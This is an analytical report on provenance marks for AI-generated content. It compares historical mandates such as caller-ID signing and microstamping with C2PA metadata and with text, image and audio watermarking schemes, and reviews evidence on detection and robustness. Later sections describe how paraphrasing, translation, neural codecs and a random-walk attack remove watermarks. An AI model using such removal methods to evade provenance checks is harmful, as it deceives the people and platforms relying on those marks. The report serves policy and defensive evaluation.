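Fraudulent callers often display a false number, such as that of the victim's bank. STIR/SHAKEN, a set of technical standards that the FCC began requiring in 2020, is supposed to stop them. Of the six cases, it is the most similar to signed metadata for AI content, because it also attaches a cryptographic signature to a claim about origin.

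When a call begins, the caller's phone company creates a data packet containing the calling number, the company's identity and one of three levels of attestation. At level A, the company vouches that it knows the customer and that the customer has the right to use the number. At level B, it knows the customer but can't confirm that right. At level C, it vouches for neither and identifies only the point where the call entered its network. The company signs the packet and sends it with the call. The recipient's phone company verifies the signature with a public key and can use the result in deciding whether to block the call or label it suspicious. A governing body decides which companies may hold signing certificates, and 11 approved authorities issue them.

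The signature travels only over networks that use internet technology, so it is normally lost if a call passes through an older network. Signatures are least common among small carriers. TNS, which sells call-screening services, found that the biggest US carriers signed 86% of the traffic between them in 2024. For 2025, TNS put the figure at 85% for the biggest carriers but only 17.5% for traffic between smaller ones, according to BriefGlance's *Robocall Mitigation Gap Widens Between US Telecom Giants and Smaller Carriers*.

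A call with a valid signature can still be a robocall, which is automated and often fraudulent. TransNexus' *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from February 2026* (2026) drew on calls from 1,557 originating companies and found robocalls among the signed ones. The company's *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from August 2026* (2026) again include robocalls at all three levels. TransNexus and TNS sell products against robocalls, so they have an interest in describing the problem as serious, but their findings agree with the regulator's view.

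A fraudulent call can get a genuine signature without anyone breaking the cryptography. A careless or complicit phone company can give level A to a customer it has never checked. A fraudster can also rent a number legitimately and receive a correct A, because the attestation covers the right to use the number, not the purpose of the call. TNS also describes SIM box fraud, in which a device holding many SIM cards feeds calls into a mobile network as though they came from ordinary phones.

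In *Call Authentication Trust Anchor*, a proposal from May 2026, the FCC says the framework relies on the expectation that companies will sign calls and assign the proper level. The commission proposes to put the criteria for each level in its own rules, end several exemptions and make companies investigate the networks from which they accept calls. Most of these changes regulate process, because a technical standard could not make the signers honest. The signatures still help trace suspicious calls, since they show which company vouched for each one.

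### A mark that nobody manufactured

In 2007 California passed a law requiring new models of semiautomatic pistol to stamp microscopic characters on each cartridge case when fired. The characters had to identify the pistol's make, model and serial number, so that police could link a case found at a crime scene to a particular gun. The law originally required the mark in two places on each case, but since 2020 it has required only one.

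The legislature foresaw that the technology might not be ready, so it delayed the requirement until the state's Department of Justice certified that more than one manufacturer could use the technology free of patent restrictions. The department did so in May 2013. The state's lawyers later conceded in court that the certificate dealt only with patents, so it did not establish that anyone could buy the technology.

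The National Shooting Sports Foundation, which represents the gun industry, sued, arguing that nobody could comply. It relied on a maxim in California's Civil Code that "the law never requires impossibilities". The Washington Examiner's *California Supreme Court throws out lawsuit challenging unusual bullet identification law* reports that the state's lawyers replied that microstamping was an emerging technology and that legislatures often pass laws to force an industry to innovate. A lower court accepted that proof of impossibility could defeat the requirement.

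The California Supreme Court, in *National Shooting Sports Foundation, Inc. v. State of California* (2018), reversed that decision. It assumed for the sake of argument that compliance was impossible and still refused to invalidate the law. The court held that the maxim helps judges interpret a statute, and may sometimes reveal an exception the legislature intended, but does not let them strike a statute down. One justice agreed with the result but objected that the majority had also ruled out individual exceptions. Legal Planet's *California Supreme Court Rejects Ploy to Limit the Legislature's Authority* (2018), by environmental law scholars, welcomed the ruling because many environmental statutes also demand technology that does not yet exist.

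No microstamping pistols went on sale in California after the legal victory. By March 2023 the state's list of approved handguns had 832 entries, all older models that the law allowed to stay on sale. The state had approved no new semiautomatic pistol since May 2013. These figures come from the U.S. District Court for the Central District of California's *Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2023), which blocked enforcement of the requirements for microstamping and two other features. The judge found that no manufacturer in the world offered microstamping. He based the ruling on the constitutional right to bear arms, which the state court had not been asked to consider.

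The manufacturers' refusal doesn't prove that the technology was impossible. They opposed the law and could keep selling their older models, so they had little reason to develop a part that would help the state enforce it. A mandate meant to force innovation needs either a willing supplier or a market too valuable for companies to give up, and California weakened that market pressure by exempting existing models.

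The legislature tried again in 2023 with a new law. From January 2028, dealers may sell newly made semiautomatic pistols only if the pistols are certified as microstamping-enabled, but this requirement takes effect only after two official findings. The first, made in July 2025, was that engraved firing pins can produce a readable mark, according to the California Department of Justice's *Senate Bill (SB) 452 Microstamping*. For the second, the department must determine by July 2027 whether the parts are available at reasonable prices and whether people can readily buy pistols that have them. Suppliers must submit samples to a certified laboratory, which tests them against published performance standards.

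The department was also supposed to fund at least one licensed producer by 1 July 2026. A month later, Edwards (2026), in *California Microstamping Deadline Quietly Passes. What Happens Next?*, found no sign that it had. Edwards writes for a gun-rights outlet and infers this from the lack of an announcement, so an unpublicised grant may exist. Even with a supplier, gun makers say that an owner could easily alter or destroy the engraved pin to prevent a mark. The law forbids alterations made for that purpose, according to Giffords' *Microstamping/Ballistic Identification in California*, but this is unlikely to deter someone planning a murder.

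### What separated success from failure

Four conditions explain much of the difference between these cases: the mandate covers a physical quantity that an agreed instrument can measure, it regulates a small number of companies, equipment to read the mark is already in place, and nobody gains much by defeating the mark.

| Mandate | Agreed instrument | Who had to cooperate | Equipment to read the mark | Who gains by defeating it |
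|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advertisement loudness | Standard meter | Stations and pay-TV companies | Not needed | Advertisers, slightly |
| Caption quality | None | Distributors, programme makers and captioners | Already in television sets | Nobody, though accuracy costs money |
| V-chip | For the code, not for the rating | Networks, set makers and parents | In new sets | Hardly anyone |
| Broadcast flag | For the code | Broadcasters and all makers of digital receivers | Planned, never required | People who want to copy programmes |
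| STIR/SHAKEN | For the signature, not for the facts behind it | Every phone company on a call's route | Only on internet-based networks | Fraudulent callers |
| Microstamping | Laboratory standard, since 2025 | Pistol makers and parts suppliers | Police laboratories | Armed criminals |

The loudness mandate comes closest to meeting all four conditions, and it is the only case in which officials recorded an early improvement in what the public had complained about. Six American cases can't establish how much each condition matters, particularly since a court stopped one mandate before it began and nobody has manufactured the product that another requires. The list of conditions is also incomplete. The V-chip met most of them, but few families used it because parents had to find it and switch it on.

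Some marks on AI outputs meet these conditions better than others. A visible label of fixed height is like the loudness of an advertisement, since anyone can measure it and the provider's software can apply it automatically. Any compliant meter can measure any advertisement, but watermarks have no common instrument yet, and detecting one usually requires its own provider's detector.

The number of regulated companies is also misleading. A few large providers supply most of the popular services, and many of them have signed the EU code, but anyone can download an open-weight model, whose parameters are public, and run it without the marking step. Officials can at least find pistol makers and phone companies, which need factories and networks, but someone running an image generator on a home computer is much harder to find.

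AI has a clear advantage on only one condition, reading equipment. Television owners had to buy a new set to get a V-chip, whereas a platform or browser can add a detector through a software update and check content without any action by the user. That would avoid the V-chip's main problem if the companies that run them agree to do it or the law requires it.

The greatest difficulty is with people who want to deceive. A caller-ID signature makes a call look more trustworthy, and an unsigned call looks suspicious, so a fraudster wants a signature. But an AI mark is a warning to viewers, so a fraudster wants to remove it. If people learn to expect marks on AI content, a fake picture that has lost its mark may even look more trustworthy than it would have before. Signatures on genuine photographs, such as those that California's camera rule will encourage from 2028, give honest people a reason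 to keep them, as caller-ID signatures do. But as with caller ID, a valid signature doesn't rule out deception, since a camera can correctly sign a photograph of a screen showing a fake.

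## How do provenance marks work?

A provider can show where content came from by attaching a signed statement to the file, hiding a watermark in the content, or keeping a record of what its system produced. Investigators can also search unmarked content for traces of AI. These techniques provide different kinds of evidence, and a negative result is much more useful from some than from others.

### Signed metadata

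The main standard for signed metadata comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), a joint project of more than 300 organisations and individuals. The EU code requires signed metadata without naming a standard, but IPTC, a standards body for the news media, considers C2PA's standard the only technology that meets the code's criteria.

The technical specification, C2PA's *Content Credentials*, defines a package of information called a manifest. An image generator that follows the specification creates one in four steps:

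1. It writes a set of statements about the picture, known as assertions. One lists what happened to the picture, such as "created" or "edited", and another contains a hash of the file.
2. It gathers references to the assertions into a single record, the claim.
3. It signs the claim with a private key, a secret number that only the signer should hold.
4. It stores the assertions, the claim and the signature in the picture file, along with a certificate that identifies the signer.

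A hash is a short code calculated from the file's data. The same data always gives the same hash, but changing one pixel gives a completely different one. Nobody can feasibly construct a second file with the same hash, so the hash ties the manifest to one exact version of the picture.

Software that checks the file recalculates the hash and compares it with the one in the manifest. It then verifies the signature with the signer's public key. The certificate shows whose key it is, and a certificate authority signs the certificate after checking the holder's identity. That authority may have its own certificate from a higher authority, and the chain must end at an authority on C2PA's trust list. Web browsers use the same kind of chain to check that a site is genuine. Certificates expire, so a manifest should also include a timestamp from a trusted service to show that the signer's certificate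 was valid when the manifest was made.

Editing software that supports the standard adds a new manifest and keeps the earlier one as an "ingredient". A picture can then carry a history showing, for example, that a camera took it and that an AI tool later replaced the sky.

A valid manifest shows that the holder of a particular key signed particular statements about this exact file, and the chance of an unrelated file passing by accident is practically zero. C2PA (2025) explains that its system checks whether the information is well formed, untampered with and signed by someone on the trust list, but not whether it is true. The result also depends on the key staying secret. The EU code requires signatories to protect their keys except where that isn't possible, for instance when a generator runs on the user's own computer.

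Missing metadata, however, is almost no evidence. Social media platforms routinely resize or compress pictures, which changes the hash, and many discard the manifest. A picture without a manifest could be an old photograph, the output of a generator that doesn't use C2PA, or a marked AI image that someone has uploaded and downloaded again. C2PA's remedy is to keep a copy of the manifest in an online repository. If the picture also carries a watermark containing an identifier, a checker can use it to retrieve the manifest. This is one practical benefit of using metadata and a watermark together, as the EU code requires for most media.

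### The green-list watermark for text

Because chat text can't carry metadata, its mark has to be in the choice of words. Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023), in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*, proposed a method that still serves as the standard introduction to the subject. Before the model produces each token, the software does the following:

1. It calculates a hash of the previous token and uses it to start a random number generator.
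2. The generator splits the model's whole vocabulary into a "green" list, containing a share γ of the tokens, and a "red" list containing the rest.
3. The software adds a constant, δ, to the model's raw score for every green token, and then converts the scores into probabilities.
4. It draws the next token from those probabilities in the usual way.

Adding δ multiplies the odds of a green token against a red one by e^δ, or about 7.4 if δ is 2. If two words are equally likely and only one is green, the green word's probability rises from 50% to 88%. But if a red word starts with a probability of 99%, it still has a probability of about 93% afterward. This is deliberate, because banning red words altogether could stop a model from writing "Obama" after "Barack". The watermark is therefore strong where many next words are plausible (high entropy) and weak in text such as computer code or short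 factual answers, where the next word is often nearly certain.

The detector needs only the rule for making the lists, including any secret key that the provider has added to the hash, so it can run without the model. It goes through the text, reconstructs the green list at each position and counts the green tokens. Kirchenbauer and colleagues note that a provider can publish the rule so that anyone can run the detector, or keep it secret and answer queries through an online service.

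To decide whether the count is suspiciously high, the detector compares it with what chance would produce. Let T be the number of tokens and G the number of green ones. If the writer knew nothing of the lists, each token has a probability γ of being green. Treating the tokens as independent, G then has an average of γT and a variance of Tγ(1 − γ). Subtracting the average and dividing by the standard deviation gives the detector's score:

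z = (G − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ))

The table shows three cases with γ = 0.5. The last column uses the normal approximation to the distribution of G.

| Tokens | Green tokens | Expected by chance | Standard deviation | z | Unmarked texts that score at least as high |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 124 (62%) | 100 | 7.1 | 3.4 | About 1 in 3,000 |
| 400 | 248 (62%) | 200 | 10 | 4.8 | About 1 in 1.3 million |
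| 200 | 104 (52%) | 100 | 7.1 | 0.6 | Nearly 3 in 10 |

Kirchenbauer and colleagues use a cut-off of z = 4, which about one in 30,000 unmarked texts exceeds. The detector therefore finds the watermark in the 400-token text but misses it in both shorter ones. For a given share of green tokens, z grows with the square root of the length, so doubling z requires four times as much text. A text that is 62% green reaches the cut-off at about 280 tokens, while a text that is 52% green needs about 10,000. The EU code's 200-token minimum is therefore a poor guide to detectability by itself, because a story and a piece of technical boilerplate of that length can contain very different amounts of evidence.

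In the original experiment, most texts scored well above the watermark detector's cut-off. The researchers generated about 500 passages of 200 tokens with γ = 0.5 and δ = 2. The average passage had about 160 green tokens, and the detector caught 98.4% of the passages. But the researchers used a small model from 2022 to continue news-style articles, which left plenty of choice between tokens. Most of the misses were low-entropy passages, typically ones in which the model repeated memorized human writing.

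The cut-off fixes the false-positive rate, while the number of misses depends on the text's entropy, as *BiMark* (2025) notes. This helps a regulator, who can set the risk of false accusations in advance. But the calculation assumes that tokens are independent, and repetition breaks that assumption. If "Obama" is green after "Barack", an article that uses the full name 50 times gets 50 green tokens from one chance assignment. Counting each repeated pair only once largely solves the problem.

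A positive result means that the text contains far more green tokens than chance would explain, probably because the watermarked model produced much of it. The person who submitted the text may be quoting the model. A negative result could mean that a person or another company's model wrote the text, or that the marked text was too short or predictable to detect.

Some versions use one green list for the whole text instead of changing the list at every token. *Watermarking Language Models for Many Adaptive Users* (2024) describes a scheme of this kind in which the list is the secret key. Replacing one word then can't affect how the detector classifies the next, so the mark survives editing better, but an outsider who collects enough text can more easily work out which words are green.

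### SynthID-Text's tournament

Google's SynthID-Text, the most widely used text watermark, has been in its Gemini chatbot since 2024. *Watermarks Without Verification* (Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday, 2026) reports that Anthropic uses a watermark based on SynthID-Text in Claude models released after 2 August 2026. SynthID-Text changes how the software draws a token but leaves the model's scores unchanged.

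*Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (Dathathri, See and colleagues, 2024) describes a way to choose each token through a knockout tournament. The software combines a secret key with the last four tokens to produce a random seed. The seed determines several scoring functions, each of which gives every token in the vocabulary a 0 or a 1. For a tournament with three rounds, the software draws eight candidates from the model's ordinary probabilities, and the same token may be drawn more than once. It pairs the candidates at random, and the one in each pair with the higher score under the first function advances. The second round uses the second function, and the final uses the third. The software breaks ties at random in every round, and the winner becomes the next token.

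The detector uses the key to recalculate the scores of every token in a text, then averages them. Unmarked text averages about 0.5, and watermarked text scores higher because its tokens won their tournaments. Dathathri and colleagues generally used 30 rounds, so a 200-token text supplies 6,000 scores. Later rounds add less evidence because earlier ones remove much of the randomness in the choice of token. Actually running a 30-round tournament would require more than a billion candidates for each token, so the researchers provide a faster equivalent calculation.

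A one-round example shows why the tournament need not change the model's probabilities. Suppose the model gives "overcast" a probability of 70% and "grey" 30%, and the software draws two candidates:

- Both are "overcast" 49% of the time, and both are "grey" 9% of the time. The watermark has no influence in either case.
- The two words differ 42% of the time. Averaged over all possible seeds, each of them wins half of these contests.

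"Overcast" therefore wins 49% + 21% = 70% of the time, exactly as it would without a watermark. But the winner's average score rises from 0.5 to about 0.6, and the detector looks for this increase. If the model had given one word a 99% probability, the candidates would have differed only 2% of the time and the average would have been about 0.505. Like the green list, the tournament adds little detectable signal to predictable text.

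### Does the watermark change the model's choices?

Researchers call a scheme distortionary if it changes the probabilities from which the model's words are drawn. The green list does this by favouring some words over others. Nemecek and colleagues report that this usually causes a modest rise in perplexity, a measure of how unlikely a text is according to a language model. SynthID-Text preserves the probabilities on average when each contest has two candidates. Using three or more gives a stronger watermark but distorts the probabilities. In the example above, a single three-way contest would reduce the probability of "overcast" from 70% to about 68%.

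Google uses the non-distortionary setting in Gemini. It compared user feedback on nearly 20 million responses, some watermarked and some not, and the share of thumbs-up ratings differed by 0.01%, well within the range of chance. Google ran this test itself, but the result matches the mathematical prediction.

However, the guarantee covers only a single response. With a fixed key, the draws favor the same tokens whenever the same context recurs, so several answers to one prompt become more alike than they would be without the watermark. Within one response, repeated contexts could even push the model into a loop, so SynthID-Text skips the watermark when the same four tokens have already appeared.

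Both the green list and the tournament operate only when the software draws a token, so users of open-weight models can leave them out. In *Watermarking Large Language Models in Europe*, Souverain (2025) reviews ways to build the watermark into the model itself. A developer can train one model to imitate the output of a watermarked one, or add a small secret pattern to the model's parameters. Souverain concludes that no existing method meets all four of the EU's quality requirements, but recommends more research on watermarks built into the model.

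### Marks that carry a message

The published version of SynthID-Text is a zero-bit watermark, so its detector can find the mark but can't read any other information from it. A multi-bit watermark carries a short message, such as the model's version or an account number. The software can encode the message by using it to choose the key or the division of the vocabulary. Sixteen bits are enough to distinguish 65,536 accounts, but the detector has to recover each bit from the text, so the text generally needs to be longer.

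A provider can also identify customers without embedding any message, by giving each customer a separate key and testing a suspicious text against all of them. Nemecek and colleagues point out that nobody outside the company could tell whether it uses separate keys or a single shared one. Anthropic says its watermark cannot be traced to a person, organisation or conversation, but that depends on how it manages its keys as well as on the watermark's design.

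The choice of key also determines who can run the detector. Most schemes use the same secret key for marking and detection, so publishing the key would let anyone produce the mark as well as detect it. Researchers have designed alternatives in which anyone can check the mark with a public key but only the provider can create it.

### Images, sound and video

Images have much more room for a watermark than text because a generator can change thousands of pixels very slightly without anyone noticing. *Secure and Robust Watermarking for AI-generated Images* (Cao, Li and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two ways of adding a watermark.

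A provider can mark an image after generation by running it through a program that makes small changes to its pixels. This works on images from any model, so a company that builds an app on somebody else's generator can add its own mark. Cao and colleagues consider such marks more vulnerable to changes in an image's geometry, since the mark isn't part of how the image was made.

The alternative is to mark the picture during generation. Most image generators are diffusion models, which start with random noise and gradually turn it into a picture. The provider can hide a pattern in the starting noise, and the finished picture keeps traces of it. The detector finds the pattern by working backwards from the picture to estimate the original noise. The EU code allows both approaches but encourages companies that make models to build the watermark in, so that businesses using those models don't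 have to add one.

Many image watermarks encode a string of bits. The provider chooses a message and usually adds redundant bits so that the detector can recover the message despite some errors. A secret key determines how the software turns the bits into a pattern. The detector extracts a string from the suspect image and counts how many of its bits match the expected string.

If the image carries no watermark, each extracted bit should match by chance half the time, like a coin toss. For a string of n bits and a cut-off of k matches, the false-positive rate is the probability of getting at least k heads in n tosses:

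false-positive rate = [C(n, k) + C(n, k + 1) + … + C(n, n)] / 2ⁿ

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k positions out of n. The next table applies the formula to a 32-bit string. Its last column shows how many marked images the detector would catch if each bit had a 10% chance of being flipped by editing.

| Matches required | False-positive rate | Edited marked images detected |
|---|---|---|
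| 32 of 32 | 1 in 4.3 billion | 3% |
| 28 of 32 | About 1 in 104,000 | 79% |
| 24 of 32 | About 1 in 290 | 99.7% |

A standard that fixed the false-positive rate at, say, 1 in 100,000 would largely determine the cut-off, and companies' detection rates would then be comparable on the same set of edited images.

Testing for many messages also raises the false-positive rate. If a provider compares an image with the strings of 1,000 customers and accepts 28 matching bits with any one string as a detection, the rate can rise to almost 1%. The coin-toss assumption may not hold, because a real detector could favour certain bits on certain kinds of picture. Running the detector on a large set of unmarked images would test the calculated rate.

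The same reasoning applies to sound and video. An audio watermark slightly changes the sound wave, and a video watermark can repeat the string across many frames. Repetition lets the detector combine weak evidence from several places, so a long clip is generally easier to identify than a short one.

### Fingerprints and logs

A provider can recognise its outputs without putting anything in them by keeping a full log of each output or the compact fingerprints that the EU code also allows. Wilson Sonsini's *EU Commission Publishes AI Transparency Code of Practice* (2026) explains that a fingerprint can still match after someone has altered the content.

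A simple image fingerprint shrinks the picture to an eight-by-eight grid of grey squares and records, in 64 bits, whether each square is lighter or darker than the average. Compression or a small change in brightness alters few of these bits, so the software looks for a near match. The hash in a C2PA manifest, by contrast, is useful because the smallest change alters it completely.

Near matches between fingerprints can mislead. If somebody uses an AI tool to remove a lamp post from a real photograph, the output's fingerprint will be very close to the original's. A match then shows that the provider's system produced something similar, but not that it produced the picture being checked. C2PA accepts fingerprints for finding a lost manifest, but recommends that a person review the match.

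The EU code suggests that logging may suit text and fingerprinting may suit audio and visual content. An exact log can be strong evidence that a system produced a passage, even one too short or predictable to hold a watermark. Dathathri and colleagues object that storing every interaction raises privacy concerns and requires an ever-growing record. The code limits these records to outputs and requires signatories to let users control what is logged and how long it is kept. This protects users, but a failed search may then show only that somebody deleted the entry.

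### Detecting unmarked content

Forensic detection needs no cooperation from the provider. For text, a developer can train a classifier on examples of human and machine writing, or use a language model to measure how predictable the words are. For images, detection software checks for regularities that generators tend to leave.

Forensic tools have no key or deliberate signal to look for, so they rely on differences between AI and human content, which may shrink as models improve. Dathathri and colleagues also note that text classifiers perform poorly on unfamiliar kinds of writing and may wrongly flag more work by non-native speakers. OpenAI withdrew its own text classifier in 2023 because of low accuracy. Designers can calculate the false-positive rate of some watermark detectors in advance, but they have to measure a forensic tool's rate through testing, and the result may not hold for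 a different group of writers.

Bontcheva and colleagues judged forensic tools too immature to meet the AI Act's quality requirements, so the code makes them optional. A signatory may use one to look for its own outputs after someone has removed the marks, and may share the results only with verified experts. A 2026 article in Verfassungsblog, a constitutional law blog, accepts that the tools are unreliable but argues that the code dismisses them too early. Forensic detection may be the only remedy against people who remove marks or choose a generator that never adds them.

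The objection is a good reason to fund and test these tools, but a weaker reason to require providers to supply them. Each provider is responsible for its own system, while the hardest cases come from systems whose makers ignore the rules. For now, a forensic result is better used as a reason to investigate than as proof that AI made something.

### Comparing the techniques

| Technique | Who can check | What a positive result shows | What it cannot show |
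|---|---|---|---|
| Signed metadata | Anyone with C2PA software | The holder of a key signed these statements about this exact file | Whether the statements are true, or anything about a file without metadata |
| Text watermark | Usually only those with the secret key or access to the provider's detector | The wording fits one provider's key far better than chance would explain | Who had the ideas, or whether AI wrote a short or predictable text |
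| Image, audio or video watermark | Usually the same | The content carries a signal that matches one provider's | How much of the content AI made, unless the mark records it |
| Fingerprint | Whoever can search the database | The provider recorded something very similar | Whether this exact version came from the AI system |
| Log | The provider, or those it allows to search | The provider's system produced the same output | Anything about other systems or deleted entries |
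| Forensic detection | Anyone with the tool | The content resembles known AI outputs | Its origin with a dependable error rate |

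## Do marks survive editing, removal and forgery?

Once content leaves a provider's system, its mark can fail in three ways. Ordinary handling may damage it, someone may remove it on purpose, or someone may copy it onto content the system never made. A watermark can do well against one of these threats and badly against another. For instance, a watermark that survives heavy editing also remains on content that someone has edited to change its meaning.

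### Ordinary handling

The EU code sorts ordinary handling into three groups:

- changes that leave the content in place, such as compression, added noise, screenshots and swapping a word for a synonym
- changes that shift or reshape the content, such as cropping, rotation, a change of pitch, paraphrasing and rounds of translation
- trips through the physical world, such as printing and scanning a picture, filming a screen or recording a loudspeaker

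Signatories must also make detection work after local changes, for example when a user blurs faces in a picture for privacy before checking it.

Text watermarks have the weakest results. In *Robust Text Watermarking for Large Language Models via Dual Semantic Embeddings*, Schäfer, Pilaszewicz and Wunder (2026) had a small language model write 200-token passages with 11 kinds of watermark, then used a stronger model to paraphrase or translate them. They set each detector's cut-off to wrongly flag about 1% of unmarked English passages. The table gives the share of marked passages that four of the detectors caught.

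| Watermark | Unedited | Paraphrased | Translated into German | Translated into French |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SynthID-Text (open version) | 99.9% | 42.3% | 2.3% | 2.5% |
| Green list | 99.9% | 19.9% | 2.7% | 1.9% |
| ATW | 100% | 64.6% | 1.3% | 0.3% |
| DEW, stronger setting | 99.9% | 54.3% | 52.1% | 29.9% |

After translation, SynthID-Text's detector flagged little more than 1% of marked text, about the rate at which it flags unmarked English text. ATW, which adapts its signal to the meaning of the preceding words, survived paraphrasing best but was useless after translation. DEW, the researchers' own design, also gives words with similar meanings similar scores, so a translated word can keep some of its signal. DEW modestly reduced text quality, as rated by another language model. A regulator who tested only paraphrasing would rank these watermarks differently from one who tested only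 translation. The 1% rate may also not hold for German or French, because the researchers set the detection cut-offs on English text.

Even light editing can weaken a text watermark considerably. Delbianco, Tohmé and Acciarri (2026), in *Watermarking*, calculate the loss for schemes in which each token's score depends on that token and the h tokens before it. If an editor replaces each token with probability δ, the share of the evidence that survives is:

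ρ = (1 − δ)^(h + 1)

In SynthID-Text, each token's signal generally depends on the four tokens before it, so replacing 10% of the tokens leaves about 59% of the evidence. The detector can't identify which tokens still carry the signal and has to average over all of them. If ρ is the share of evidence left, the text must be 1/ρ² times as long to give the same confidence. That factor is 2.9 with 10% of the tokens replaced and 9.3 with 20%, so a watermark that needed 200 tokens before editing would need about 570 or 1,860. Delbianco and colleagues conclude from a simulation that texts near the EU code's 200-token minimum may be too short for a firm verdict after ordinary editing. Their formula assumes that replacements fall at random. Concentrated edits, such as rewriting one paragraph and leaving the next alone, would do less damage.

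Tamim and Khan (2026), in *AI Watermark Evidence Fails Forensic Readiness*, got much worse results. They paraphrased texts carrying three kinds of watermark and compared only those the detectors had caught before paraphrasing. The mark disappeared from every paraphrase for two of the methods, and from 58 of 59 for an open version of SynthID-Text. However, the detectors had caught only 20 of the 90 original texts, so all 200 paraphrases in this comparison came from those 20. Two of the detectors used a very strict cut-off and flagged none of 237 paraphrased human texts. The SynthID-Text detector wrongly flagged 5.4% of 184 such texts.

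Detection rates also depend on which language model wrote the text. Tamim and Khan cite an earlier benchmark, WaterPark, in which the green-list detector caught 86% of one model's texts and 33% of another's under the same attack. A provider allowed to choose the test model could therefore report very different figures for the same watermark.

Image watermarks do far better. *SynthID-Image* (Gowal, Bunel and colleagues, 2025) tested a version of Google's image watermark that the company supplies to partners. The researchers applied 30 everyday changes, at random strengths, to 10,000 pictures. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the detector found 99.98% of the marks, compared with 66% to 91% for seven rival watermarks. With every change at its most severe, it still found 99.7%. Google's researchers chose the changes and tested their own product, so an independent test might produce worse results.

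The rivals' robustness varied widely with the kind of edit. One of them, StegaStamp, survived added noise every time but only about a quarter of the changes to an image's geometry. Severe combinations of changes reduced the rivals' detection rates to between 4% and 56%. An average over many kinds of editing would hide these differences, so a standard would need a minimum detection rate for each kind.

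People also increasingly edit pictures with AI, for instance to swap an object or change the style. Lee and Cho (2026), in *Latent Watermarks under Generative Editing*, tested eight watermarks with five such tools at a false-positive rate of about 1%. After one edit, seven remained detectable in 98.6% to 100% of pictures. The eighth, Tree-Ring, was detectable in 63% to 80%, and in only 6% after five edits in a row with one of the tools.

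A watermark can be damaged even if its detection rate is still perfect. Lee and Cho also measured the gap between the scores of marked and unmarked pictures. For the six watermarks they could compare, the first edit reduced this gap to between 56% and 70% of its original size, although most detection rates barely changed. A mark weakened in this way may pass one test and fail after the next round of compression.

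Audio marks are more fragile. *Codecs* are programs that compress and reconstruct audio, and newer ones use neural networks. *Cross-Codec Robustness in Speech Watermarking* (2026) reports that recent speech watermarks survive many kinds of conventional processing but remain vulnerable to neural codecs not used in their training. *Deep Audio Watermarks are Shallow* (2025) found no speech watermark that was robust to every class of change. In *Latent Audio Watermarking for Robustness to Neural Codec Resynthesis* (2026), four passes through one neural codec left only 11.2% of AudioSeal's marks detectable, compared with 89.3% for a new method called DeltaMark. But DeltaMark's detector could read the full hidden message in only about a quarter of the clips. A mark may therefore still show that a clip came from AI when it can no longer identify the model or account.

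Training a watermark on some neural codecs seems to help it survive others. Marks can be lost even without an attacker, because a phone or messaging app that adopted a neural codec could erase them unintentionally. A mark that survives digital compression may also not survive being played through a loudspeaker and re-recorded, which adds echo and background noise.

*VideoMarkBench* (2025) tested four leading video watermarks against 12 kinds of change and concluded that they were not robust to a wide range of these changes.

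### The impossibility theorem

These tests cover only particular watermarks and changes. In *Watermarks in the Sand*, Zhang, Edelman and colleagues (2023) proved that, under two assumptions, no watermark can withstand a capable attacker. They call a watermark *strong* if no attacker with limited computing power can erase it without a significant loss of quality. A *weak* watermark only has to survive a specified set of changes.

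The first assumption is that the attacker can tell whether a new answer to the original prompt is at least as good as the marked one. The second is that the attacker can make small random changes that preserve quality reasonably often, and that a long enough series of these changes can lead to any other good answer.

In the proof, two good answers to a prompt are connected if a small change turns one into the other. The attacker starts at the marked answer and makes these small changes at random, rejecting any that lower the quality. After enough changes, the result no longer depends on the starting answer. It doesn't depend on the watermark's secret key either, because the attacker never used the key to choose a change. The detector therefore flags the final answer with a probability of at most its false-positive rate, as it would any other answer written without the key.

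If ε is the false-positive rate, the attacker succeeds with a probability of about (1 − ε)/2 under the basic version of the theorem. The probability is halved because this version guarantees a successful walk only from answers of at least middling quality. A fuller version extends the second assumption to nearly all answers and brings the probability close to 1 − ε. With a false-positive rate of 1%, the two probabilities are roughly 50% and 99%. The number of changes the attacker must try grows in proportion to the length of the walk, and is larger if few changes preserve quality.

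Zhang and colleagues also ran the attack on three text watermarks and two image watermarks, and it defeated all five. For the green-list watermark, the average detection score fell from 6.2 to 1.6, below the usual cut-off of 4. A comparison of the texts before and after the attack, made with GPT-4, showed only a slight decline in quality.

The theorem doesn't imply that every watermark in use is worthless, as Delbianco and colleagues point out. It also puts no limit on how long the walk may take for a particular prompt, so removal could be possible but too slow to be practical. The second assumption fails if a prompt has only one good answer, but then there is no room for a watermark either.

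The attacker also ends up with an answer that is as good as the original but may differ in content. This is fine for a student who needs any good essay on a topic, but less convenient for a fraudster who needs a picture of a particular person's face in a particular place, because far fewer pictures would meet that need.

Some watermarks can still be guaranteed to survive limited editing. *Edit Distance Robust Watermarks via Indexing Pseudorandom Codes* (2024) describes a text watermark that provably survives when an attacker inserts, deletes or replaces a fixed fraction of the tokens, however long the text. But *The Coding Limits of Robust Watermarking for Generative Models* (2025) derives a level of corruption beyond which one family of cryptographic watermarks can't be robust, however much computing power either side has.

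Attacks will probably get easier over time. Zhang and colleagues expect both assumptions to become easier to satisfy as models improve, because a model that can write a good answer can usually recognise one too.

### Is a removable mark still worth requiring?

Defenders of watermarks reply that a removable mark can still be useful, because most people won't bother to remove it. Gowal and colleagues accept that perfect security is impossible and aim to make large-scale attacks by outsiders too expensive. Zhang and colleagues themselves list uses for weak watermarks, such as keeping AI output out of training data, tracing exact copies and making cheating less convenient.

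There is some evidence that designers can make marks harder to remove. *Reject and Report* (2026) tested an image watermark called Tripwire-WM against seven kinds of damage, including two in which another AI model regenerated the picture. The detector still accepted at least 85.5% of the marked pictures after each kind of damage.

Whether this is good enough depends on what the law is for. The EU code's list of dangers includes misinformation, manipulation at scale, fraud, impersonation and the deception of consumers. Suppose that careless users make 900 of every 1,000 fakes and a detector catches 95% of them, while determined deceivers make the other 100 and it catches 5% of those. The detector then catches 860 of the 1,000, or 86%. That would be very useful to a platform that wants to label what people casually share. But a bank that wants to stop cloned voices from authorising payments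 mainly faces determined deceivers, and the detector catches only 5% of their fakes.

The reply is also weaker for text than for images. Many people run a draft through a second chatbot to improve the style, and they may remove the watermark without knowing it was there, so careless users are not always easy to catch.

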